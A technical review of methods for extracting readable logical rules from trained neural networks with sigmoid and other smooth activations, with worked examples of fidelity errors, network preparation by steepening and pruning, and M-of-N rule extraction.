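# Extracting logical rules from neural networks with smooth activation functions

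## Units, rules and the problem of smooth activations

Rule extraction restates what a trained neural network has learned as logical rules that a person can read. A neural network is a computer model made of many small numerical components. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the network gives mostly correct answers on a collection of examples. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 1996), gives several reasons why reading the weights is of little use. A typical network has hundreds or thousands of them, and the effect of one input often depends on the values of other inputs. Training also tends to spread a feature that an expert would recognise over many components.

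Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, called the trained network a "black box" and described two resulting problems that give people practical reasons to want rules. Users can hardly be confident in decisions they cannot follow, and nobody can directly move the network's knowledge into a system that is not a neural network. Craven defines the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions.

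El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers, date the first method for extracting rules from neural networks to 1988. The work followed Rumelhart and colleagues' 1986 publication of backpropagation, still the standard way to train networks with several layers. By 1991 several research groups had compared networks with programs that learn readable rules, and on some problems the networks predicted better. Many researchers knew expert systems, programs that reason with hand-written if-then rules, and wanted the networks' knowledge in the same form. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) begins its history with Gallant's connectionist expert systems, in which simple on/off units encoded logical conditions. Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, extracted rules from trained networks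 and tried the method on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Two years later Towell and Shavlik loaded approximate rules about DNA into a network, trained it, and extracted corrected rules. El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that interest fell after the 1990s and has returned in recent years.

### What a unit computes

The components of a network are its units, and they stand in layers. Input units hold the features of a case, output units hold the answer, and hidden units lie in between. Each hidden or output unit first computes its net input, a weighted sum plus a constant:

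net = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wn·an + b

Here a1 to an are the activations (output values) of the units that feed into this one, w1 to wn are the weights on those connections, and b is the bias, which shifts the sum. Some papers, including Towell and Shavlik's, use the opposite sign convention and subtract the bias. The unit then applies an activation function to the net input to produce its own activation.

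The simplest activation function is the threshold function, which gives 1 if the net input reaches zero and 0 otherwise. A unit of this kind is either on or off. The logistic sigmoid replaces the jump with a slope:

sigmoid(net) = 1 / (1 + e^(−net))

The sigmoid and threshold functions nearly coincide far from zero, where the sigmoid of 5 is 0.993 and the sigmoid of −5 is 0.007. They differ more near zero, where the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, the sigmoid of −1 is 0.27, and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. Backpropagation needs the slope of the activation function to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. With a threshold function, a small change in net input almost always leaves the output unchanged, so the calculation gives no guidance on how to adjust the weights.

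### What a rule looks like

Threshold units with on/off inputs translate into rules exactly. Craven gives an example with five inputs, here called p, q, r, s and t. Their weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. If p and q are on and t is off, the net input is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, because r and s cannot lower it. So the unit is on whenever "p and q and not t" holds. The rule needs all three conditions. Without "not t", for instance, the net input can fall to −3.

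A list of conditions that must all hold, such as "p and q and not t", is a conjunction. This unit has two more, "p and q and r" and "p and r and not t", and together the three cover every case in which it is on. Joining them with "or" gives the unit's disjunctive normal form, or DNF:

(p and q and r) or (p and q and not t) or (p and r and not t)

The list is somewhat repetitive because all three conjunctions contain p and each adds two of the same three conditions. An M-of-N rule holds when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Using one shortens the whole description to "p, and at least 2 of {q, r, not t}". Towell and Shavlik, who built an extraction method around this form, point out that it loses no generality, because it is an ordinary conjunction when M = N and an ordinary "or" when M = 1.

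A decision tree tests the conditions in sequence, and the result of each test determines the next. For this unit, a tree might begin "if p is off, the answer is no; otherwise, test q" and continue until every branch ends in a yes or a no. Each path that ends in a yes is a conjunction, so a tree converts easily into DNF.

A sigmoid output unit needs a definition of when it is "on". Craven observes that anyone who uses a network to classify things already has one, because they need a procedure for turning activations into answers. A common procedure is to answer "yes" if the activation is at least 0.5. Since the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, this is equivalent to testing whether the net input is at least zero. The five-input unit's three conjunctions therefore remain exactly right when a sigmoid replaces its threshold function.

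So smoothness causes no problem in an output unit with on/off inputs and a cut at 0.5. A hidden unit is different because it passes its activation, such as 0.73 or 0.27, to the next layer without a cut.

### Three approaches to extraction

Decompositional extraction describes each hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed into it. It then combines these descriptions, usually by substitution, which replaces each hidden unit mentioned in a rule with the rule for that unit. For example, if the output is on when "g or k" holds, g is on when "p and q" holds, and k is on when r is, then the output is on when "(p and q) or r" holds. Huynh's *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation* describes the order that many of these methods follow. They first explain the output in terms of the hidden units, then explain the hidden units in terms of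 the inputs, and finally merge the two sets of rules.

Pedagogical extraction treats the network as a black box. It feeds the network inputs, records the outputs and learns rules from the pairs, without examining the units. Craven's algorithm, Trepan, grows a decision tree this way and can query the network on any input.

Eclectic extraction mixes the two, but papers use the term loosely. *X-TREPAN* (2015) credits the category to Andrews and colleagues, whose 1995 survey shaped much of the later literature. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call a method eclectic if it examines the units but produces rules that link inputs directly to outputs. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) describes a different mixture. Its method, HERETIC, trains a small decision tree on the inputs and outputs of each unit, treating each one as a black box within a decompositional scheme.

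The word "local" has a different meaning in the older papers. Craven calls methods "local" if they describe units one at a time and "global" if they describe the whole network. In current work on explaining AI systems, a local explanation covers a single input. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) still uses the basic split between pedagogical and decompositional methods to classify the field.

### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

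Once there are rules, two different comparisons are possible. Fidelity compares them with the network, and accuracy compares them with the truth:

fidelity = inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer / all inputs tested

accuracy = inputs on which the rules give the correct answer / all inputs tested

The rules' accuracy, their fidelity to the network and the network's own accuracy constrain one another. If a network is right on 90% of inputs and the rules agree with it on 95%, the rules are right on between 85% and 95%. They reach 95% if every disagreement corrects one of the network's mistakes, and 85% if every disagreement falls on an input that the network got right. Accuracy is enough for someone who wants a good classifier in readable form, but someone who wants to know how this particular network behaves needs fidelity, including fidelity to its mistakes.

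Perfect fidelity is easy to achieve if nobody has to read the rules. A network with on/off inputs and a fixed set of answers has finitely many possible inputs, so, as Craven notes, some finite set of rules always describes it exactly. One could list every input with its answer. But one of the networks from which Towell and Shavlik extracted rules takes a sequence of 57 DNA nucleotides, each of four kinds, which makes about 2 × 10^34 possible inputs. Rules are therefore also judged on a third criterion, comprehensibility, meaning how easily a person can understand them. Towell and Shavlik concede that the concept is ill-defined. In practice, researchers mostly count the rules and the conditions in each rule, which can at least identify rule sets that are far too long to understand.

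### The binary reading

Decompositional extraction would be straightforward if hidden units were threshold units, and for a long time researchers treated them as if they were. Towell and Shavlik explicitly assume that every unit has an activation near one or near zero. They say most extraction methods rely on this assumption, and they don't consider it very restrictive, since making a sigmoid steeper can bring it arbitrarily close to a step function. Their 1991 paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, also reports that examination of trained networks supports the assumption.

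Craven disagrees with treating hidden units as binary. Units in trained networks, Craven writes, often use graded activation values, in which case a method that assumes binary values starts from a poor approximation.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. The 1991 paper used networks whose initial weights had been set from logical rules, so the units already had rule-like functions when training began. Craven is writing about trained networks in general, where training moves a hidden unit's activation towards zero or one only if that reduces the error. The favourable evidence therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary networks. The assumption has nonetheless persisted. *NN2Rules* (2022) described existing decompositional methods as assuming one hidden layer of sigmoid units with "soft-binary" outputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe the assumption slightly more generally, as requiring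 activations to be discrete after training, which allows more than two values.

### A network that the binary reading gets wrong

A very small network is enough to show what can go wrong. It has four on/off inputs, x1 to x4, and two hidden units:

h1 = sigmoid(2x1 + 2x2 − 3)

h2 = sigmoid(2x3 + 2x4 − 3)

The output is "yes" when 4h1 + 4h2 − 3.5 is at least 0, and "no" otherwise.

The net input of h1 is −3 when neither of its inputs is on, −1 when one is on and 1 when both are. Its activation is therefore 0.05, 0.27 or 0.73. The same values apply to h2 and its own inputs.

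Now read the hidden units as binary, with a cut at 0.5. Only 0.73 lies above the cut, so h1 is on exactly when "x1 and x2" holds, and h2 is on exactly when "x3 and x4" holds. Next comes the output. With h1 fully on and h2 fully off, its net input is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, which is enough for a yes. With both off it is −3.5. So the output is "h1 or h2", and substitution gives a tidy DNF for the whole network:

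(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)

It is wrong. The table compares it with what the network computes, grouping the sixteen possible input combinations by how many inputs are on in each pair (in either order).

| On in each pair | Number of inputs | Hidden activations | Net input of the output unit | Network | Binary reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.05, 0.05 | −3.12 | no | no |
| 1 and 0 | 4 | 0.27, 0.05 | −2.23 | no | no |
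| 1 and 1 | 4 | 0.27, 0.27 | −1.35 | no | no |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 0.73, 0.05 | −0.39 | no | **yes** |
| 2 and 1 | 4 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.73, 0.73 | 2.35 | yes | yes |

The network outputs yes exactly when at least 3 of the 4 inputs are on. The extracted rules differ from it on two inputs, (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1), where they output yes instead of no. Their fidelity over all sixteen inputs is 14/16, or 87.5%, but it would be much lower on data in which those two inputs were common.

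The descriptions of h1 and h2 are both correct at the 0.5 cut on every input, and "h1 or h2" correctly describes what the output unit would do if its inputs were exactly 0 or 1. The error comes from combining these descriptions, which treats the hidden units' activations as binary. On (1,1,0,0), the binary reading gives h1 a contribution of 4, but its actual contribution is 4 × 0.73, or 2.92. Adding the 0.19 from h2 brings the total to 3.11, which is below the output unit's threshold of 3.5.

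The rules can also misrepresent how the network reaches an output, even when they agree with it. On the input (1,1,1,0), both give yes. In the binary reading, h1 alone is enough to produce this answer, but in the network the answer also depends on a contribution of 1.08 from h2, which the binary reading counts as off.

Depending on the task, a test of accuracy might not reveal the mistake. If the correct answer were "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)", the rules would score 100% and the network 87.5%, but the rules would still be wrong about what the network does with (1,1,0,0).

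Moving the cut does not help, because the three values of h1 have three different effects. When h1 is 0.05, the output is no whatever x3 and x4 are. When h1 is 0.27, the output is yes only if both are on. When h1 is 0.73, the output is yes if at least one is on. Any on/off description of h1 has to merge two of these cases, and no rule for the output can then separate them.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* argues that extracting rules after training introduces an "irreducible fidelity gap". This is too pessimistic for this network, since "at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, x4}" is a short rule and matches it on all sixteen inputs. Restricting each hidden unit to two values makes the gap irreducible here. A decompositional procedure therefore has to either get hidden units to stay near 0 and 1 in the first place or pass more than "on" and "off" from one layer to the next.

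## Training and pruning a network so that its units can be read

The most direct way to get hidden units' activations near 0 or 1 is to make their sigmoids steeper. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by a number m greater than 1 has the same effect as making its sigmoid m times as steep, because it multiplies the net input by m. The net input keeps its sign, so the unit still crosses 0.5 at the same point, but its activations on either side move closer to 0 or 1.

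### Steepening the sigmoid

Doubling the weights and biases of h1 and h2 in the four-input example network gives:

h1 = sigmoid(4x1 + 4x2 − 6)

h2 = sigmoid(4x3 + 4x4 − 6)

The three possible activations of each unit change from 0.05, 0.27 and 0.73 to 0.002, 0.12 and 0.88. The output unit still gives a "yes" when 4h1 + 4h2 − 3.5 is at least 0.

| On in each pair | Output net input, original | Output net input, doubled | Original answer | Answer after doubling |
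|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −3.12 | −3.48 | no | no |
| 1 and 0 | −2.23 | −3.01 | no | no |
| 1 and 1 | −1.35 | −2.55 | no | no |
| 2 and 0 | −0.39 | 0.03 | no | **yes** |
| 2 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| 2 and 2 | 2.35 | 3.55 | yes | yes |

The binary reading, "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)", now matches the network on all sixteen inputs. The rule is unchanged, because h1 and h2 still cross 0.5 on the same inputs. Doubling changed the network, which originally computed "at least 3 of 4", so the rule is still wrong about the original network on (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1). The match is narrow, because with a factor of 1.9 instead of 2, the output's net input on those two inputs is −0.007 and the network still gives its original answer.

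Nearly binary units can compute the original function, but they must be connected differently. A single hidden unit, sigmoid(10x1 + 10x2 + 10x3 + 10x4 − 25), has an activation of 0.007 when two inputs are on and 0.993 when three are. Its binary reading, "at least 3 of 4", is correct. A network built on this unit would give the same sixteen outputs as the original without grouping the inputs into pairs. So rules extracted from a modified network can match every output of the original and still misdescribe how the original computes them.

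The usual way to check whether preparation has worked is to run the data through the network and plot a histogram of each hidden unit's activations. Over the sixteen inputs, h1 has four activations at 0.05, eight at 0.27 and four at 0.73. Doubling moves these groups to 0.002, 0.12 and 0.88, which looks like a success. The damage shows up only when we compare the old and new networks' answers, which differ on two of the sixteen inputs. Comparing accuracy before and after is a weaker test, because doubling would raise accuracy if the correct answers happened to follow the rule.

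Small errors can add up even when the histogram is good. Eight hidden units with activations of 0.12, each with an output weight of 4, together add 3.8 to the output's net input, but the binary reading treats all eight as off.

Training with a steep sigmoid from the start avoids producing an earlier network that the rules fail to describe. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* recommends this, with a multiplier above 100 on the net input. The steepness makes training harder, because backpropagation relies on the slope of the activation function. At a net input of 0.1, an ordinary sigmoid has a slope of about 0.25. With a multiplier of 100, the slope there is 0.0045, and at 0.2 it is practically zero, so only units with net inputs very close to zero get a useful signal.

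*Hide-and-Seek* (2020) describes a gentler version called "slope annealing", which starts with a multiplier of 1 and raises it gradually during training. *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) makes each unit's slope k trainable and adds −log|k| to the error, which rewards steeper slopes, but with a smaller reward for each further increase. The same paper considers an entropy penalty, which is largest for an activation of 0.5 and zero for an activation of 0 or 1. This penalty generally worked, but its strength was hard to set across different layers.

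### Moving hidden activations apart

Huynh, at the University of Maryland, left the sigmoid alone and changed what training minimises. Ordinary backpropagation reduces the output error E and accepts any hidden activations that achieve this. Huynh's method adds a second term that falls as the hidden activations for different training examples move apart:

E2 = −½ × the sum of (a_pk − a_qk)² over all pairs of examples p, q and all hidden units k

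Here a_pk is the activation of hidden unit k on example p. Training minimises αE + βE2, where α and β are positive and add up to 1. Although the sum runs over all pairs, its derivative is simple and requires only one extra number per unit, the unit's average activation over the training set. For each example, the term moves the unit's activation away from this average, so activations above it rise and those below it fall.

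Huynh plotted the hidden activations of a network trained to sort noisy waves into three classes. With ordinary training, many examples lay scattered between the three groups, and adding the new term moved the groups towards the corners. The table gives averages over 100 runs on each of four data sets. Its last two columns show how many connections from inputs to hidden units remained after a simple pruning step.

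| Data set | Rules, ordinary | Rules, new term | Rule accuracy, ordinary | Rule accuracy, new term | Connections left, ordinary | Connections left, new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 70 | 42 | 85.2% | 85.5% | 53 of 86 | 55 of 86 |
| Yeast | 91 | 75 | 51.9% | 52.0% | 17 of 27 | 18 of 27 |
| Nursery | 192 | 137 | 87.9% | 87.5% | 43 of 78 | 45 of 78 |
| Splice | 567 | 268 | 92.0% | 90.4% | 240 of 482 | 441 of 482 |

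The rule sets shrink by between a sixth and a half, and accuracy barely changes. These accuracy figures compare the rules with the correct answers, so they don't show whether the rules also became more faithful to their networks. The method fails when β is too large, because training then drives all activations into the corners and classification suffers. On a fifth data set, image segmentation, accuracy fell as β rose, and Huynh left that data set out of the results. In *Extracting Symbolic Representations Learned by Neural Networks*, Huynh (2012) later extended the approach to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

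González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, similarly pushed the hidden units of already trained networks towards −1 or 1, the limits of their activation range. Their penalty compared each unit's average distance from zero with a target of 0.99. They increased the penalty's strength step by step until accuracy fell, then restored the last weights from before the drop. A unit stuck at 1 on every input satisfies the penalty but carries no information, so the method has to rely on the accuracy check to detect such units.

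For image networks, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a training penalty that leaves only a few filters (detectors of local visual patterns) strongly active for each class. Treating each filter as on or off then loses less information, and the rule sets are often more than 60% smaller with no loss of accuracy or fidelity.

### Weight decay and pruning

A unit with perfectly binary activations can still be unreadable if it depends on eighty inputs. Pruning removes connections, and weight decay prepares for it by adding a penalty on the size of the weights to the training error. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, used this penalty for each weight w:

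ε1 × βw² / (1 + βw²) + ε2 × w²

The constants ε1 and ε2 set the strength of the two parts. The first part levels off as a weight grows. For example, with β = 10, the fraction is 0.09 for a weight of 0.1, 0.91 for a weight of 1 and 0.996 for a weight of 5. Trimming a large weight therefore reduces this part only slightly, and taking a small weight to zero reduces it more. The second part keeps growing with the weight, which limits the growth of large weights.

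The pruning test uses the weight w from an input to a hidden unit and the weight v from that hidden unit to an output. With on/off inputs, removing the first connection changes the output's net input by at most |v × w|. The slope of a logistic sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so the output activation changes by at most |v × w|/4. If the output was within η1 of its target of 0 or 1, and |v × w| is at most 4η2, the output stays within η1 + η2 of the target after the removal. The answer is still correct if that sum is below 0.5.

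This guarantee covers one removal at a time, but the algorithm removes every connection that passes the test. If none passes, it removes the one with the smallest product. It then retrains the network and stops if accuracy has fallen below a threshold, which Lu and colleagues set at 90%.

On an artificial task of grouping people by age and salary, Lu and colleagues report that pruning cut the network from 386 connections to 17 and removed one of its four hidden units. The pruned network classified 96.3% of the training cases correctly, and they report that its rules matched the rule that had generated the data. On five harder tasks, the pruned networks reached only 90% to 92% accuracy on the training data, barely above the accuracy floor. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the networks were more accurate before pruning, so the extracted rules describe the less accurate versions.

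Some units keep too many inputs even after pruning. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, Setiono (1997) trained a small new network to reproduce each such unit's activation values, pruned that network too, and repeated the process until every unit had few inputs.

Weight decay makes connections easier to remove, but it also makes the activations of smooth units harder to read as on or off, because shrinking the weights has the opposite effect to steepening. For example, halving the weights and bias of h1 in the example network changes its activations from 0.05, 0.27 and 0.73 to 0.18, 0.38 and 0.62. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* combined gentle weight decay with a binary reading, but its networks started from logical rules, and its extraction method also retrained the biases to suit that reading.

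González and colleagues measured this conflict. They trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce 20 known logical functions perfectly, then retrained them in different ways before extracting rules. Pruning alone removed a large share of the connections but spread the activations more evenly across the range. Networks first retrained with the penalty that favors extreme activations kept their activations near the ends of the range but lost far fewer connections. Huynh's splice results fit the same pattern, since 441 connections survived under the new term and 240 under ordinary training.

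None of the retraining methods changed accuracy much when the rules could cut a unit's range anywhere. When the rules could cut it only at the midpoint, accuracy fell clearly for networks that had only been pruned, but not for those that had also been trained with the penalty. González and colleagues suggest that pruning packs more of the logic into each remaining unit, so that describing the unit takes more than two states. Pruning is therefore a poor way to prepare a network for a binary reading unless something else keeps the activations near the ends of their range.

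### Łukasiewicz networks

A more drastic option is to design the network so that its units correspond to logical operations from the start. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) trained networks in which every unit's value is exactly −1 or 1, so reading the units as binary involves no approximation. They had to replace backpropagation with a search for weights that satisfy a set of constraints.

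Łukasiewicz networks keep intermediate activations and change the logic instead. In Łukasiewicz logic a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the basic operations are:

not x = 1 − x

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x or y = min(1, x + y)

These operations agree with ordinary logic when the values are 0 or 1. For values between 0 and 1, they give graded results, so if x is 0.7 and y is 0.6, "x and y" is 0.3.

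The units use an activation function that leaves net inputs between 0 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest to that range. A unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 then computes max(0, x + y − 1), which is "x and y". *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* describes the general case, in which a unit has any number of inputs with weights of −1 or 1, and −1 stands for "not". The unit is an "and" if its bias is 1 minus the number of positive weights, and an "or" if its bias equals the number of negative weights. If every unit meets one of these conditions, substituting the units' formulas into one another gives an exact formula for the whole network. The formula remains exact for intermediate activations such as 0.3, because it passes them on without rounding them to 0 or 1.

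The exactness depends on those restrictions. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) cites a theorem that Łukasiewicz formulas can express only functions made of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. A logistic sigmoid therefore has no exact formula because it is curved, and neither does a unit that halves its input, because one half is not an integer.

Related work uses networks with ReLU units, which output the net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives an extraction algorithm for them but notes that trained networks don't have integer weights unless training enforces this. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) extends the approach to fractional and real weights, for networks whose outputs stay between 0 and 1.

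Getting integer weights is the hard part. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* compares three training methods on six data sets, with ten trials each:

- Levenberg–Marquardt training takes large steps based on an estimate of the error's curvature. It reached integer weights in all ten trials on MONK-3, a small artificial benchmark, and in none on breast cancer data.
- Straight-through estimation computes answers with rounded weights but adjusts unrounded copies of them. It always ends with integers, but many of the units are neither an "and" nor an "or".
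- Proximal regularisation penalises weights that are far from −1, 0 and 1. It also always ends with integers, but on five of the six data sets it collapsed to the same answer for every case.

Only one trial on these data sets produced a formula that needed no approximation. The formula, "not (body shape or jacket colour)", came from MONK-3 and is correct on 97.2% of the test cases, compared with the method's average of 71.4% on MONK-3. Even when the data came from a Łukasiewicz formula, Levenberg–Marquardt training recovered it exactly in only one trial out of ten for one formula and five out of ten for another.

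For a unit that is neither an "and" nor an "or", the method splits it in every possible way into two-input units and keeps the closest candidate. It measures closeness on a finite grid of input values:

λ = e^(−mean absolute error)

A λ of 1 means that the two functions agree at every grid point. The paper describes the remaining error as "bounded and measurable", but λ is an average, so it does not limit the worst-case error. A λ of 0.95 corresponds to a mean error of about 0.05, which could be an error of 0.05 everywhere or a completely wrong value at one grid point in twenty. Calculating λ for each unit also does not show how the errors combine in later layers.

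### Bernstein networks

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth activation function whose shape is easy to analyse, the Bernstein polynomial. This is a weighted sum of fixed bell-like and sloping curves on a limited interval. Training adjusts the weights, so each unit learns its own curve. The Bernstein network is the student, and it learns to match both the correct answers and the outputs of a larger, ordinary network, the teacher.

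Extraction cuts each first-layer unit's curve at its turning points, at the points where its curvature changes direction, and at evenly spaced points in between. Each resulting interval corresponds to a condition on the inputs:

low ≤ w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b ≤ high

The method combines at most two or three of these conditions into a rule and labels the rule with the network's most common answer among the training cases it covers. It then selects a small set of rules that cover many cases with few conflicts. Because the labels come from the network's final answers, the method does not describe the later layers and needs no substitution. This makes it closer to eclectic than to purely decompositional extraction.

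On MAGIC, a data set of telescope readings, the method produced 24 to 46 rules on average, with a fidelity of 91.8% to 94.6%. ECLAIRE, the best earlier decompositional method in the comparison, produced 396 rules with a fidelity of 89.4%. Accuracy was similar, at 82.8% to 84.4% for the new method and 84.6% for ECLAIRE. The rule counts somewhat overstate the new method's advantage, since each of its conditions on MAGIC can combine three features. On census data, 29 to 85 rules covered 78% to 96% of cases, and a small decision tree handled the rest. The combined system was 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the Bernstein network.

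These fidelities also concern the "underlying network", by which Gamal El-Din and colleagues generally mean the Bernstein network, not its teacher. Fidelity to the teacher can be quite different, because the Bernstein network doesn't always agree with its teacher.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

Steepening, pruning and retraining all change a network to some degree, so rules read from the result may not explain the original network's decisions. A network designed to be readable is a different network altogether, and is little help in explaining why an existing one turned down a loan application last year. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* follows Cynthia Rudin in replying that high-stakes decisions should not rest on an unreadable model in the first place, because an explanation fitted afterwards is an approximation and can be wrong in ways that nobody notices. This is a good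 reason for a lender to choose a readable system for future applications, but it doesn't help explain decisions already made.

Programs can also learn readable rules directly from data, and the evidence that training a network first gives better rules is mixed. Lu and colleagues compared their pruned networks with C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, on eight tasks. On test data the networks did better on three tasks, equally well on one and worse on four, although their rules were often shorter. González and colleagues found a clearer advantage for networks when data was scarce. With a quarter of the possible inputs used for training, rules from pruned networks beat C4.5's on 16 of 20 functions, while rules from networks without retraining did not differ significantly from C4.5's.

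Readable networks are not yet good enough to replace large language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The parts needed for a simple task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues say that such models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

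They also tried to connect a readable model to an existing one by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. Training penalises the pair if switching from one model to the other partway through changes the ordinary model's predictions. This addresses the objection more directly than a free-standing replacement does, because it ties the readable model's intermediate steps, as well as its answers, to the network being explained. The results so far are preliminary.

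## Turning a nearly binary unit into a rule

Decompositional extraction begins with single units, however the network was prepared. Smoothness causes no trouble yet if a unit's inputs are all 0 or 1, because a sigmoid unit with a cut at 0.5 is then equivalent to a threshold unit, however shallow its slope. A different cut only shifts the bias. For example, the sigmoid reaches 0.7 at a net input of about 0.85, so a unit with a cut at 0.7 is on when its net input is at least that high. Tsukimoto (1997), in *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks*, points out that the same approach works for any monotonic activation function.

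This stage is difficult because a unit with n on/off inputs has 2^n input combinations, and a useful rule has to describe the ones that turn the unit on without listing them. Units in later layers receive activations that are only close to 0 or 1, and all the methods below treat these as exactly 0 or 1.

### Subset search

The most direct method is to search for sets of conditions that guarantee the unit is on. A set does this if the net input reaches zero even when every other input takes its least favourable value, which is off if the input's weight is positive and on if it is negative.

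Take a unit with inputs a, b, c and d, weights of 2, 2, 2 and −2, and a bias of −3. The search starts with single conditions. If a is on, the worst case has b and c off and d on, for a net input of 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, so a alone guarantees nothing. No other single condition works, and neither does any pair: "a and b" can fall to −1, and so can "a and not d". Four sets of three succeed, each with a worst case of exactly 1:

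(a and b and c) or (a and b and not d) or (a and c and not d) or (b and c and not d)

The set of all four conditions also succeeds, but it is redundant because the shorter conjunctions already cover it, so the search drops it.

The signs of the weights narrow the search. Turning on an input with a negative weight can never help turn the unit on, so d can appear only as "not d", and a, b and c can appear only without "not". Each input's condition is either included or left out, so n inputs give 2^n sets to try. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets. Towell and Shavlik's network for DNA sequences has 228 input units, and a unit connected to all of them would have about 4 × 10^68 sets.

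For some units, every equivalent DNF is enormous, so a better search does not solve the problem. One example is a unit that is on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on. For each input combination with exactly ten on, the DNF must have a conjunction that covers it. That conjunction must include all ten active inputs, because if it left one out, it would still hold after that input went off, when only nine were on and the unit was off. A conjunction that requires those ten inputs cannot cover any other combination with exactly ten on. The DNF therefore needs a separate conjunction for each of the 184,756 ways of choosing 10 inputs from 20. The M-of-N rule "at least 10 of 20" expresses the same condition in a single rule.

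Practical versions of subset search therefore stop early. According to Towell and Shavlik, Saito and Nakano (1988) allowed at most four conditions per rule and still got more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units. A fixed limit on conditions also fails when the true rules are long. Towell and Shavlik's own version, which they built for comparison, limits the number of rules instead. For each unit, it finds a limited number of sets of positive inputs that are strong enough to turn the unit on. For each of these sets, it then finds a limited number of sets of negative inputs that would turn the unit off again, and adds them as exceptions. If these limits make the search miss a positive set, the rules fail to fire on some inputs that turn the unit on, and if an exception is missed, the rules fire when the unit is off.

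### Grouping the weights

The four conjunctions for the unit with inputs a to d amount to "at least 3 of {a, b, c, not d}". Towell and Shavlik noticed that the output of subset search often had a hidden structure of this kind, and they designed a method to find M-of-N rules directly. Its central idea is that inputs with similar weights are interchangeable, so that only the number of active inputs in each group matters. It has six steps:

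1. Group the weights of each hidden and output unit. Every weight starts in a group of its own, and the two closest groups merge repeatedly until no two are closer than 0.25.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete groups that have no bearing on whether the unit is on. One test is arithmetical: a group goes if no combination of the others leaves it able to change the result. The other test uses the training examples: a group goes if setting its contribution to zero never changes the unit's state on any of them.
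4. Freeze the weights and retrain only the biases, with a sigmoid at least five times as steep as usual. This step is necessary because the earlier ones can change when a unit is on.
5. Write each unit as a weighted rule, such as "6.1 × (number of true conditions among A, C and F) > 10.9".
6. Remove the weights from the rule where possible. If that would take more than five separate rules, leave the weighted rule as it is.

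The weighted rule in step 5 comes from an example in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. The unit has seven inputs, A to G, and turns on when its weighted inputs total more than 10.9. After steps 1 and 2, A, C and F have a weight of 6.1 and the other four have a weight of 1.1. One heavy input plus all four light ones gives 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is not enough, but two heavy inputs alone give 12.2, which is. The light group never changes the result, so step 3 deletes it, and the unit becomes "at least 2 of {A, C, F}".

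Deleting the light group is safe here, but it would not be if the threshold were 10.3. One heavy input and all four light ones would then turn the unit on, which happens on three of the 128 input combinations. The arithmetical test would keep the light group. If none of those three combinations occurred in the training data, the test on training examples would delete the group, and the rule would be wrong on all three.

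Units with two groups that matter show how much step 6 can compress. Towell and Shavlik give this weighted rule:

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

Two conditions from the first group are enough (10.2), as are one from the first and two from the second (12.1), or all three from the second (10.5). One from each group is not enough (8.6). This gives three rules: "at least 2 of {B, C, D, E}", "at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z}", and "X and Y and Z". In DNF, they would need 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 conjunctions.

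The method needs only modest computation. Grouping takes time proportional to the square of the number of inputs per unit, and the deletion tests take time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of training examples. The length of the retraining in step 4 is unpredictable, but it adjusts only biases, in a network that usually has less than a tenth of its original connections. Towell and Shavlik describe the whole method's running time as approximately cubic in the number of inputs per unit, compared with exponential for subset search.

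### Tests on DNA and on artificial problems

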